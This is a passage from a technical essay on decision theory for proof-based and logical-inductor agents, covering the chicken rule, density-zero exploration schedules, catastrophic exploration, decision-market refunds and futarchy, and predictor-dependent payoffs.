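3. It follows that "if A = 10 then U = 0" is provable, because its first half is provably false.
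4. If the agent finds this proof before the correct one for the ten, it compares 5 with 0 and takes the five.
5. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if 'A = 5' is provable, then A = 5".

The last step uses Löb's theorem: if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ", then PA proves φ. When φ is "A = 5", PA therefore proves, with no remaining assumption, that the agent takes the five. If PA proves only truths, the agent does take it. The fourth step requires the agent to know the order in which it searches for proofs. Without this, the same argument would also prove "A = 10", and PA would contradict itself.

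Vladimir Nesov fixed this by adding a check before the search for payoffs. If the agent finds a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. This is called the chicken rule, or playing chicken with the universe. Taking the action would make the proof's conclusion false, so if PA is sound, no such proof exists and the rule, unlike ε-exploration, never has to force an action. The agent can then no longer reach "if A = 10 then U = 0" by first proving that it will not take the ten.

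Benson-Tilsen shows that the order of the search can have the same effect. In his model, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs for each action and records the first one it can prove. Suppose the list for the five starts with 5 and the list for the ten starts with 0. A proof that the agent will not take the ten would lead it to record 0 for the ten and take the five, so by Löb's theorem it again takes the five. If the list for the ten starts with 10, this argument fails. More generally, an agent that checks the highest possible payoff first will record that payoff for any action it proves it will not take, which gives it the strongest reason to take the action. Benson-Tilsen proves that, in his model, starting every list at or above the highest possible payoff is the only search strategy guaranteed to find the best action when the agent knows only the actions and the possible payoffs.

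This result helps interpret cousin_it's comment on Garrabrant's post, that agents with a halting oracle need no chicken rule. The oracle alone is not enough, since Benson-Tilsen's agent has one and can still take the five. But an agent that searches for the best outcomes first needs no separate rule, because its search has the same effect.

### Where a proof-based agent takes the other action

The chicken rule leaves the agent with a strange idea of what would happen if it acted differently. A sentence is provable in PA exactly when it is true in every model of PA, meaning every structure that satisfies the axioms. The ordinary whole numbers are one model. Other models, called nonstandard models, also contain "numbers" larger than every ordinary number.

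Suppose the agent takes the ten. Because of the chicken rule, "A ≠ 5" has no proof, so "A = 5" must be true in some model. It is false in the ordinary numbers, where the program outputs 10, so the model must be nonstandard. In such a model, one of the extra numbers can meet the arithmetical definition of "a proof that A ≠ 5", although it does not correspond to any finite proof. The chicken rule applies in that model, so the program takes the five.

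The agent can take the five only when the rule fires. To take it by comparing payoffs, the agent would need the model to contain a "proof" of a false payoff for one of the bills. Combined with the real proof of the correct payoff, this would give a "proof" that the agent does not take that bill, and the rule would fire before the agent compared any payoffs. The agent's counterfactuals therefore describe what happens when the rule fires, much as an exploring agent's conditional expectations for an action it avoids describe what happens when it explores.

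This matters when the payoff depends on what is provable. Suppose the ten pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent will not take it, in which case it pays nothing. An agent that took the ten would receive $10, since no such proof could exist. But an agent with a best-first search can prove that if it takes the ten, such a proof exists. It concludes that the ten would pay nothing and takes the five.

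Benson-Tilsen has two further reservations about the rule. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge on purpose, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its code. The rule also assumes that the agent can find every relevant proof. An agent that searches only up to a certain length might find a spurious proof about an action without finding the longer proof that it will not take that action.

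The most direct probabilistic version of the rule would have the agent take an action whenever its probability is exactly zero. This fails in a logical inductor because a price of 0.000001 would not trigger the rule, so the agent could never take the action while its price tended to zero. The self-prediction clause instead uses a positive threshold, ε. If the price stays below ε, the agent takes the action every time, and traders can profit by betting on it.

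### Whether the trials must really happen

The chicken rule works without firing, which suggests that an agent could avoid spurious counterfactuals without trying bad actions. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018) develops this idea for evidential decision theory (EDT). It starts from the fact that the belief that keeps an agent taking the $5 is extremely unstable. If the agent takes the $10 with any positive probability t, however small, then the probability that it takes the $10 and receives $10 is also t, so the conditional probability of receiving $10 given that it takes the $10 is t/t = 1. At t = 0 the ratio is undefined, but the agent can use its limit as t approaches zero, which is 1.

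Game theorists had already used small imagined mistakes to choose between equilibria. In Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, each player's strategy must remain a best response when every player makes every possible mistake with a small probability, for some sequence of these probabilities that shrinks to zero. The mistakes serve only to determine which responses to them would be sensible, and nobody makes them in the equilibrium itself.

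The post applies a similar idea to programs that consult a conditional oracle. A program can query the oracle to learn whether the probability of one event given another is above or below some number. The oracle's answers are about the programs' behaviour, which depends on those answers, so the two must be consistent. The construction uses probability distributions over the finite set of possible oracles. A distribution is fully mixed if it gives every oracle a positive probability. Any action that some possible oracle would lead to then has a positive probability, so conditioning on it is well defined.

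For distributions that are not fully mixed, the answers are limits of those for fully mixed ones. A fixed-point argument then shows that at least one distribution assigns correct answers to questions about itself. In the post's version of the five-and-ten problem, taking the ten wins and taking the five loses. For every fully mixed distribution, the conditional probability of winning is 1 for the ten and 0 for the five. An agent that takes the action with the higher conditional probability therefore chooses the ten, including in the limit. Because it takes the ten every time, it avoids the five cents a day that real exploration costs in the original problem.

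Problems with several steps are harder, as a later comment on the post acknowledges. Suppose one agent can end the game with a payoff of 0 or pass control to a second agent, who chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. The first should pass and the second should choose 1. But in one stable outcome, the first always passes and the second always chooses 1/2, because the second believes that if it chose 1, the first would probably end the game.

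This belief can survive because the imagined mistakes may be correlated. Suppose the second agent chooses 1 by mistake with a tiny probability t, and the first agent ends the game in 60% of those cases. The expected payoff given a choice of 1 is then 0.4, which is less than 1/2. As t shrinks to zero, so does the probability of this combination, but the conditional expectation stays at 0.4. The comment calls this an irrational threat that matters even though it has probability zero. It suggests letting the oracle's queries return more than two results, so that one agent could choose among all three actions, but it describes the difficulty as serious for sequential decisions and for games in which several players share a payoff.

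Imagined exploration also needs information that logical-inductor agents usually lack. The conditional oracle answers correctly about programs whose code it already has, including the one that calculates the payoff. The chicken rule needs a proof of what each action would lead to. ε-exploration needs neither, because the agent takes the action and the deductive process later lists the result. It does need a long series of similar decisions, results that arrive in time to correct the prices, a trigger that the traders cannot predict, and mistakes that the agent can survive.

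## How rarely the agent can explore

With a fixed ε, the agent loses utility to exploration forever. If ε fell towards zero, this loss would disappear in the long run, but the agent would still have to explore often enough that traders who support false prices lose money.

### Conditioning on an event whose probability tends to zero

Suppose the agent takes action A on day n with probability 1/n, and outcome B follows 70% of the time. Then P(A and B) = 0.7/n, and dividing by P(A) gives 0.7 every day. The ratio therefore has a limit of 0.7, even though P(A) and P(A and B) both tend to zero and dividing their limits would give 0/0. In this sense, exploration lets the agent condition on an event whose limiting probability is zero.

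The ratio can converge to an incorrect value. For example, if a wealthy trader held the price of "A and B" at 0.1/n, the ratio would converge to 0.1.

A falling exploration rate undermines both earlier arguments for accurate prices. Even when a theorem connects the action with its payoff, the gap between the two prices would have to shrink faster than 1/n, which the criterion does not guarantee. Unbiasedness from feedback does not help either, because if the agent takes A on a vanishing share of the selected days, a contract's average payoff tends to zero whatever the conditional price is.

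A direct betting argument still works. If the market prices B given A at 0.2, a trader who buys one contract a day gains an average of 0.5 per trial. The trader's profit grows without limit if the agent never stops taking A, the outcomes are as unpredictable as coin flips, and the results arrive promptly. No logical inductor allows such unlimited profit. If the agent takes A only finitely many times, the profit is bounded and the false price can persist.

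### How fast the rate may fall

The expected number of trials is the sum of the daily rates. The table compares three schedules for forcing one action.

| Rate on day n | Expected trials by day 1,000 | By day 1,000,000 | In total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 10,000 | infinite |
| 1/n | about 7.5 | about 14.4 | infinite |
| 2⁻ⁿ | about 1 | about 1 | 1 |

If the agent explores at a rate of 2⁻ⁿ, the wealthy trader is likely to survive. It could afford 50 losses in the simplified case, and at this rate it would lose once on average.

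If the exploration rate on day n is 1/n, the sum of the rates grows without limit, but very slowly. A trader that bets every day will eventually run out of money, although one that can afford 50 losses should last about 3 × 10²¹ days. Exploration also costs the agent very little. If it otherwise takes the ten, it loses an average of about 0.007 cents a day over the first million days by being forced to take the five.

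But a trader doesn't have to bet every day. Suppose it bets against the ten only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The exploration rates on those days are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1, so the trader can expect only one loss in total. It can therefore keep the agent taking the five on nearly all of those days.

This doesn't affect the agent's long-run average, because powers of two make up a vanishing share of all days. The same is true of any set of days on which the rates 1/n have a finite sum. The weakness matters if the decisions on those days are unusually important, or if someone wants the agent to choose well on every set of days that a simple rule can describe.

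The problem can also arise without a hostile trader. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) discusses it for reinforcement learners, which learn from rewards. A learner that explores at rate 1/t on step t may miss features of its environment that are visible only once every 2ᵗ steps. Letting the rate fall more slowly would not solve this, because there could always be rarer features.

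### Three traders against a falling rate

A reader of *What Would I Do* (Garrabrant, 2020), the transcript of a talk on self-predicting agents, asked how fast ε can shrink. Garrabrant replied that 2⁻ⁿ fails and that, surprisingly, any quickly computable rate that tends to zero also fails.

His example uses a rate of 1/n and the self-predicting agent in the left-right game, where the exploration rule applies whenever the price of "left" is below ε. The traders act only on days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, where f is a fast-growing function. There are three of them:

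- The wealthy trader has almost all the money and holds the price of winning, given left, at 0.
- The left-buyer keeps the price of "the agent goes left" slightly above 1/f(m) on day f(m), so the exploration rule does not apply.
- The right-buyer keeps the price of winning, given right, slightly above 0, so the agent prefers right.

The agent therefore goes right on each of these days. The wealthy trader loses nothing, since all its bets are void. The left-buyer loses money because it buys shares in a sentence that turns out false, but the shares get cheaper very quickly. If the days were 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and other traders sold it 100 shares each time, it would lose about 10, then 1, then 0.1, for a total of about 11. The right-buyer can lose no more than the tiny price it pays for each contract, so its total loss can also stay finite.

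A similar trick works for any other rate that tends to zero, as long as traders can compute it quickly. They bet on a day when the rate is at most 1/2, then on a later day when it is at most 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, so the rates on those days add up to at most 1. For example, the rate 1/log₂ n falls far more slowly than 1/n, so traders wait longer between bets, but it still reaches 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 on days 4, 16, 256 and 65,536.

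### A separate schedule for every set of days

Garrabrant's solution is to explore infinitely often on every set of days that a trader could pick out, while the overall rate still tends to zero. Call a set of days efficiently computable if a polynomial-time program can tell whether any given day belongs to it. Let p be a probability distribution that gives every such set X a positive probability p(X). One way to get p is to assign probabilities to programs that provably run in polynomial time. The exploration rate on day n is then

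εₙ = the sum over all X of p(X) × Xₙ,

where Xₙ = 1/k if n is the kth day in X, and Xₙ = 0 if n is not in X.

So each set has its own count of days. Suppose p gives 1/2 to the set of all days, 1/4 to the even days, 1/8 to the powers of two starting with 2, and the remaining 1/8 to all other sets. Day 1,024 is the 1,024th day overall, the 512th even day and the tenth power of two. These three sets contribute 1/2,048, 1/2,048 and 1/80 to the rate, or about 0.0135 in total. On day 1,025, only the set of all days contributes, and the total from the three sets falls to about 0.0005.

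The expected number of trials is infinite on every infinite set X in the list. The rate on the kth day of X is at least p(X)/k, so the expected number is at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …). The sum diverges and p(X) is positive, so the product is infinite.

The overall rate nevertheless tends to zero. For example, some finite group of the sets has total probability at least 0.99. The remaining sets together contribute at most 0.01 on any day, because Xₙ is never more than 1. The contribution of each set in the finite group tends to zero as its count rises, so the group eventually contributes less than 0.01, and the overall rate falls below 0.02. The same argument works for any positive target. The expected share of days on which the agent explores therefore also tends to zero, which is why this is known as density-zero exploration.

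This does not contradict the three-trader example. A program can compute εₙ to any desired accuracy by running enough of the programs on the list, but it cannot do so in polynomial time. If it could, traders could find days on which the rates add up to at most 1, as before. Those days would form an efficiently computable set, but the scheme guarantees that the rates on every infinite set of that kind add up to infinity. The list includes programs with running times of n², n³ and every higher power, so no single polynomial bounds the time needed to run them all.

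The left-buyer's costs also change. If the traders act on a set X, the left-buyer has to keep the price of "left" above p(X)/k on the kth day, and those prices add up to infinity. If other traders sell it even one share each time, it will eventually run out of money.

Traders can also choose days based on prices, which lets them pick out sets of days that no efficient program could identify without the prices. To protect against this, p should also range over rules that take prices as input.

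Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use a similar idea in a different kind of agent. Hypotheses about what to do bid for control of each decision, and on day n hypothesis i can receive an allowance of 1/(n × i²). Every hypothesis receives an infinite allowance over time, but the total paid out on day n is about 1.64/n. Unspent money accumulates, so a hypothesis that bids only on days that are powers of two keeps its allowance from the days in between. By day 2ᵏ it has received about 0.69k/i².

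They also prove that, except in trivial cases, an agent that meets their standard cannot run within the time limit they set for its hypotheses. If it could, some hypothesis could predict the agent's choice each day and forecast the maximum reward for a different option, so the agent would never test it. But the agent needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses. In both designs, the agent has to do a calculation that the strategies it tests cannot do.

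All these guarantees take effect extremely slowly. If only the three sets in the example contributed to the rate, a trader that bet on powers of two and could afford 50 losses would last for roughly 10¹⁷⁰ powers of two.

### When results arrive late

If the agent has a pseudorandom trigger, the trigger determines how often it explores. A self-predicting agent has no separate trigger, so we need a trading argument to show that it keeps exploring. Suppose it stopped going left on a set X after some day. From then on, the price of "left" on the kth day of X would have to be at least p(X)/k, or the exploration rule would apply. A trader could sell one share of "left" on each of those days and never pay out. Its income would be unlimited, so the agent cannot stop going left on X.

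In 2018, one researcher noticed that slow results can break this argument. Until the deductive process lists what the agent did, each share the trader has sold might still cost it a dollar. If results arrive slowly enough, the number of unsettled shares can grow without limit, and so can the trader's possible debt, which the definition of exploitation does not allow.

The trader could instead wait for each sale to settle before making the next, but it might then earn too little. Suppose the result from the kth day of X arrives on the 2kth. The trader would sell on the 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th days of X, and so on, and its total income would never exceed p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), which is 2p(X). With a fixed ε, its income would be unlimited however far apart the sales were, because it would make infinitely many sales at a price of at least ε.

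In a note added later, the researcher says that the difficulty disappears under a mild assumption. X need only contain an infinite, efficiently computable set B whose days are far enough apart for each result to arrive before the next day in B. The scheme gives B its own probability p(B) and count, so the price on the jth day of B must be at least p(B)/j, even if B includes only a tiny fraction of X. A trader that sells only on B therefore has unlimited income and at most one unsettled share. The agent must keep exploring on B, and therefore on X.

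Garrabrant and colleagues state the same kind of condition for unbiasedness from feedback. Their condition uses a function f, where f(n) is always greater than n and can be computed in time polynomial in f(n). The result from day f(n) must be available within time proportional to f(n+1).

### Actions that cannot be undone

A falling exploration rate keeps the losses from exploration small only if each mistake affects a single day. The agent must never take an action that destroys all future value, but density-zero exploration forces it to take every action infinitely often.

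A slower schedule does not resolve this. Suppose the agent starts exploring on day 2, the trigger behaves like independent coin flips, and exploration forces the fatal action with probability 1/n on day n. The probability that the agent is still safe after day N is (1/2) × (2/3) × (3/4) × … × ((N−1)/N), which equals 1/N. This is one in a thousand by day 1,000 and approaches zero as N grows. At a rate of 2⁻ⁿ, the agent has about a 58% chance of never taking the action, but only because the expected number of trials is finite, which also lets the wealthy trader survive. For independent trials with every rate below 1, the chance of avoiding the action forever is positive exactly when the rates have a finite sum.

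*Musings on Exploration*, a forum post critical of exploration rules, points out that the usual logical-inductor setting gives each decision its own utility score and does not add up the scores over time, so it cannot represent an action that ruins every later decision. The post argues that endless exploration guarantees catastrophe wherever such traps exist.

A commenter on the post suggested that most useful trials happen in the lives of simpler agents. An agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ could simulate one of size 10⁹⁹⁹ facing the same problem and learn from what it did. Each agent would risk a fatal trial, but few would have one. The reply was that the standard design still explores infinitely often, so learning from other agents would not make it explore less. Simulated trials are harmless if the damage stays inside the simulation, but if all the agents share one world, a single fatal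 trial could affect everyone who comes later.

Cohen and colleagues prove a related result for reinforcement learners that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every environment with computable probabilities, the agent eventually does as well as is still possible from its current position. They assume that the true environment never offers nearly maximal rewards forever. Under the stronger of two versions of asymptotic optimality, any given event then either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what they call incapacitated, meaning unable to reach any situation in which it could destroy itself.

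The proof depends on the agent having to keep trying every course of action. Suppose it tried one only ten times. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximal rewards forever after the eleventh try. The agent would do badly there, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. But if the agent keeps getting chances to do something that destroys it with probability at least 1%, its chance of surviving m separate attempts is at most 0.99ᵐ, which tends to zero as m grows.

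Asymptotic optimality does not count the harm, because it compares the agent's performance only with the best that is still possible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that once an agent is in a trap where every action is equally bad, any action is optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent may therefore have lost almost all the reward it could have earned.

Another option is to let someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that sometimes hands control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of handing over control tends to zero. This approach is safe only if the mentor can be trusted to avoid the fatal actions.

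Asking a mentor for help has limits too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat each day's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe that day. They show that, in general, an algorithm either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, the rate of asking can fall to zero while the agent's performance approaches the mentor's. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to environments with irreversible changes and infinitely many states. Their agent also has to apply what it learns in one state to similar states.

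If a logical-inductor agent had a mentor who took the ten, bets on the ten would be settled without a forced trial. But if the mentor always avoided the fatal action, every bet on that action would be void, so the market could still price those bets at any level. The agent would have to learn to avoid the action from the mentor's choices, because the conditional price would be unreliable.

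## Cancelled bets in markets that make decisions

A logical-inductor agent is a market whose prices determine the action. Economists have studied the same arrangement with human bettors. In 1999, Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on the result of each option. The decision maker takes the option with the best forecast, and the market refunds all bets on the others. These cancelled bets let traders profit from false forecasts. Hanson calls the idea futarchy when a government uses it.

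### How refunds reward a false forecast

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she corrects only A's forecast, the manager still hires B, the bets on A are void, and she earns nothing. If she also pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A. She profits from her correction to A's forecast, and her false claim about B costs her nothing because the bets on B are void.

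The size of her profit depends on the scoring rule, a formula that pays for a forecast according to what happens. In this kind of market, each forecaster receives the score of her forecast minus the score of the previous one. A scoring rule is strictly proper if an honest forecast always has a higher expected score than any other, provided the result is sure to be scored. One example is the quadratic rule, which doubles the probability the forecast gave to the actual result, then subtracts the sum of the squares of all the forecast's probabilities.

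Under this rule, raising A's forecast from 60% to 70% earns 0.14 if A finishes on time and loses 0.26 if A is late. The expert thinks A will be on time with probability 0.7, so her expected gain if the manager hires A is 0.7 × 0.14 − 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.02, which she can get only by lying about B.

An expert who thinks an option is overrated faces the same temptation. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance, but an expert thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects the forecast, the company chooses wind and her bets on solar are void. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and she can expect to earn 2/9. The company then has a 1/3 chance of a profit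 instead of 2/5.

Othman and Sandholm first analysed this failure in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Chen and colleagues report that the pair proved no scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best policy in a market whose decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. The pair also showed that a decision maker who consults only one expert can pay that expert in a way that makes the expert reveal the best option. For example, a company that wants the highest expected profit could offer the expert a share of the profit. The company would then learn which option the expert recommends, but not necessarily how much profit the expert expects from each option.

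### Why every option needs a chance

Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can make honest forecasting strictly best only if every option has a positive chance of being chosen, whatever the final forecasts are. Suppose two experts disagree only about option K, which the decision maker will certainly not take. Any given forecast has the same expected payment for both experts, because they agree about every result that could be scored. If honesty were strictly best for both, the first would expect more from reporting her own beliefs than from reporting the second's, and the second would expect the opposite. Their expected payments are the same, so honesty can't be strictly best for both.

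For an agent that always takes the five, the ten is option K.

The theorem assumes that experts consider one forecast at a time and have no other stake in the decision. An expert who trades repeatedly may mislead the others early on and profit later by correcting them. An expert who has her own reasons for wanting A to get the job may accept a loss on her forecasts.

### Dividing by the chance

If every option has a positive chance, a simple payment rule makes honesty strictly best. The market takes any strictly proper score and divides it by the probability with which the decision maker chose the option that she did choose. An option that she takes 1% of the time therefore pays 100 times as much. If d is the probability of an option, its contribution to the expected payment is

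d × (1/d) × expected score = expected score.

The probability cancels, so an expert cannot raise her expected payment by influencing the decision.

Suppose the manager hires the developer with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other developer 1% of the time. The expert can report honestly or lower B's forecast from 80% to 65%. If the manager hires B, the lie reduces the expert's expected payment by 0.045. The table gives the expert's total expected payment under three arrangements.

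| Arrangement | Honest forecast | False forecast for B |
|---|---|---|
| Best forecast always wins, other bets refunded | 0 | 0.02 |
| Best forecast wins 99% of the time, other bets refunded | 0.0002 | about 0.019 |
| Best forecast wins 99% of the time, scores divided by the chance | 0.02 | −0.025 |

Random choice alone barely reduces the reward for lying, because the false forecast for B is scored only 1% of the time. If the market divides each score by the probability of choosing that option, the false forecast lowers the expert's average score as much as if it were always scored.

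### What the payment rule costs

The expert now bears much larger risks. If she reports honestly and the manager happens to hire A, she gains 14 when A is on time and loses 26 when A is late. Her expected payment is still 0.02, but its standard deviation is about 1.8, ten times what it would be if the manager always hired A. Chen and colleagues assume that experts care only about expected payments. A more cautious expert might not take part, and the market needs a way to collect from experts who lose.

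The decision maker also takes on more liability. Chen and colleagues calculate each option's minimum chance by dividing its largest possible payment, before scaling, by the decision maker's budget. If that payment is $1 and the budget is $100, every option needs at least a 1% chance. The decision maker can then take the best of two options up to 99% of the time, but the best of ten only up to 91%. If an option's chance can come arbitrarily close to zero, her possible loss has no upper limit.

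Her promise to choose at random may not be believable either. Once the forecasts are in, a manager does not want to hire the slower developer, and Chen and colleagues see this as an obstacle to using such markets in practice. The problem is less serious for a logical-inductor agent, because the random choice can be built into its code.

The payment rule is also hard to turn into tradable shares, because the contracts need either variable payouts or large upfront payments. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, propose a share-based version with the same expected payoffs, though the distribution of payoffs may differ. In a later simulation study, *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022), artificial agents with different information use such scores to learn which action suits each situation.

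### Repetition in place of larger payments

A logical inductor does not scale its payoffs, so a false price disappears only as the losses from many trials add up. In the simplified case, with ε at 0.01, the wealthy trader had 50 and lost 1 per trial, so this took about 5,000 days. If the market multiplied payments on the ten by 100, the trader would lose 100 on the first trial, which is more than it owns. It would have to halve its bets to cover that loss, and it would then last about 100 days.

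Traders in an inductor can already make larger bets on rarer actions, within their budgets. If the exploration rate is 1/n, a trader could imitate the payment rule by buying n contracts on day n. But one bad trial could then cost it almost n dollars, so its possible loss would grow without limit as n increases. The logical induction criterion protects only against traders whose losses are bounded. Decision markets have the same problem when an option's chance of being chosen approaches zero.

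The payment rule gives human experts a reason to be honest about a single decision. An inductor guarantees no such incentive on any particular day, but it does not need to attract participants, because its traders are programs that the algorithm runs whether or not they are likely to profit.

### The dispute over futarchy

The blog post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) argues that decision markets have a more basic fault, because a conditional price shows what people would expect on learning that an option had been chosen, which may differ from what choosing it would cause. An earlier post, *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022), gives the example of a company with a terrible chief executive and rumours that the new owner hates him and plans to ruin the company out of spite. Firing him would help the company, but it would also suggest that the rumours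 are true, so the share price conditional on his dismissal may be low. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) had already described a case in which such a market leads to the wrong decision, and Caspar Oesterheld had pointed out in 2017 that futarchy amounts to evidential decision theory.

Dynomight argues that the problem remains even if the market alone makes the decision and the owner's motives play no part. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The market flips whichever coin has the higher price and pays $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads. A trader may pay more for B, even though A is more likely to land heads, because others may discover which kind of coin B is. If B always lands heads, they will bid up its price and she will win. If it always lands tails,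 they will bid down its price, so B won't be flipped and she will get her money back.

Nate Soares objected in a comment that this reasoning fails for the trader whose bid makes B the higher-priced coin. She cannot treat B's lead as evidence that someone else has found out that B always lands heads, because she caused that lead. On this view, the prices of unlikely options may be wrong, but nobody should push an option into first place unless they think it is best. Dynomight agreed that the last person to bid has a reason to bid honestly if she knows she is last, but worried that everyone would then wait until the final moment.

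*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts how Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction-market site Manifold, turned the example into a real market. Coin B's true nature was to be revealed 24 hours before the market closed. Traders at first bid B well above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but by the close the prices matched what each coin would do.

Dynomight then designed a version in which prices could stay wrong until the decision. Each day, there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that B's nature is revealed. Either event is equally likely to come first. If the market closes first with B ahead, a contract on B has a 59% chance of paying $1. If the revelation comes first, the contract pays $1 when B always lands heads and returns its price U when B always lands tails. The fair price therefore satisfies

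U = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41 × U),

which gives about 74 cents. Until the revelation, B trades above A and would win any decision made in that period. By the same calculation, B would still beat A if its chance of heads were only 43%. Soares's objection does not cover this case, because a trader can profit by pushing B into first place as long as she may get a refund later.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson accepts that the prices in both versions are biased and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He attributes the bias to new information that appears after traders set prices but before someone decides. He says he has considered this problem since 1999 and thinks organisations can avoid it by letting insiders trade and announcing when they will decide. If the timing is uncertain, they can run a new market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one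 of the options.

These remedies do not help the basic logical-inductor agent. It gets no new information between pricing its options and choosing one, and clear timing does not settle bets on an option it does not take.

Dynomight offers a proof that no change in payouts can make traders bid their true beliefs if the market refunds every bet below some price. Two traders may agree about everything that happens when the bets count but disagree about what the option would bring when the bets are refunded, and both would then pay the same for a contract. Chen and colleagues used essentially the same argument in 2011 to show that every option needs some chance of being chosen. One commenter replied that futarchy only has to choose the best option, not get every price right, but the version with the random closing date shows that it can also choose wrongly.

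Both sides accept that random decisions solve the problem, but they differ on how to make them practical. In a 2022 post, Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, the market refunds all bets and the decision maker does as she likes, perhaps following the prices. On a 20, the bets count and a coin flip decides between two options. Each option has a 1-in-40 chance of being tested, whatever its price, so neither needs a larger payment than the other. Dynomight also describes a version of the inverse-probability rule, in which an option with a low price has a one-in-ten chance of going ahead and the bets on it are ten times as large.

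*Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog, proposes rejecting about 5% of the policy changes the market would have accepted. This loses less value than adopting changes at random, and it provides evidence about what happens without a change. But the market would still never adopt a change it prices low, so a falsely low forecast for a good change could go uncorrected, just as the false price of the ten does.

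Another proposal, *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), would eliminate refunds by having people trade directly on combinations of decisions and outcomes, such as "the manager hires A and A finishes on time". Traders in a logical inductor already build their conditional contracts this way, but this does not stop the wealthy trader.

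## Predictors that cannot foresee exploration

In the five-and-ten problem, the ten is worth the same whether the agent chose it or the exploration rule forced it, so the market can learn from forced trials what the agent would get by choosing it. This changes if the payoff depends on what someone else expected the agent to do.

### Two routes to an action

An exploring agent may take an action because it has the highest conditional expectation or because the exploration rule forces it. The results may depend on the reason, which Garrabrant considers a larger problem than the harm done by occasional bad actions. For example, the two ways of choosing may need different amounts of computing time. More importantly, others may be able to predict a choice based on expectations but not a forced action. If the agent normally avoids an action, nearly all its trials of that action are forced, so the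 market's evidence comes almost entirely from cases where the action was unexpected.

*Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone who applies for a job as a security guard in a world where everyone explores. The interviewer wants a guard with too much integrity to steal. If exploration forces the guard to steal, the theft may turn out well for them, because the interviewer could not have predicted it and may see no point in punishing a one-off. The guard would then learn that stealing has good results. But an applicant whose policy was to steal would have trouble convincing the interviewer of their integrity.

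*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar mistake with driverless cars. Suppose a car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, and other drivers don't know which. Careful days bring longer journeys but fewer accidents, so the trial favours careful driving. Once many driverless cars are on the road and people know they are always careful, other drivers cut them off more often. Journeys become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

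Keeping separate records for forced and chosen actions would not help, because the wealthy trader could then misprice the ten on unforced days, just as it could if the trigger were predictable. But if traders can't predict the trigger, neither can a predictor with no more computing power than they have. In some problems, such as Troll Bridge, the agent also gets a worse outcome for exploring.

### A five-and-ten problem with a prediction

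Garrabrant shows the failure with a small change to the five-and-ten problem. Let q be the market's price for "Aₙ = 5" on day n. The agent's utility is now

Uₙ = Aₙ + 100q.

The constants are illustrative, and Garrabrant divides the total by 1,000 to keep it between 0 and 1. The agent gets a small reward for taking the 10 and a much larger one if the market predicts that it will take the 5. This is close to Newcomb's problem, except that the predictor has exactly the same beliefs as the agent.

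The price q is fixed by the time the agent acts, and it does not depend on whether the rule is about to force an action. The 10 therefore always pays 5 more than the 5. With ε at 0.01, the payoffs are:

| What the agent normally takes | q | Payoff from the 5 | Payoff from the 10 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 | 0.99 | 104 | 109 | about 104 |
| The 10 | 0.01 | 6 | 11 | about 11 |

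Suppose the agent starts by taking the 5 on 99% of days. It usually receives 104, but it receives 109 when the rule forces it to take the 10. The market learns that the 10 is worth more, and the agent begins to choose it. Anyone who keeps buying "Aₙ = 5" at 99 cents now loses money, so q falls. The 10 still pays 5 more however low q falls, so the agent never has a reason to switch back. It ends up with about 11 a day, although an agent that reliably took the 5 would get about 104.

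Traders can base their orders on the current price, so they can compare days on which q was the same. On those days, taking the 10 always did better than taking the 5. Pooling days with different values of q would make the 5 look better. For example, across 100 days from the period when q was 0.99 and 100 from the period when it was 0.01, with one forced action in each group, the agent received an average of about 103 when it took the 5 and about 12 when it took the 10. A trader who relied on these pooled averages would lose money to one who compared days with the same q.

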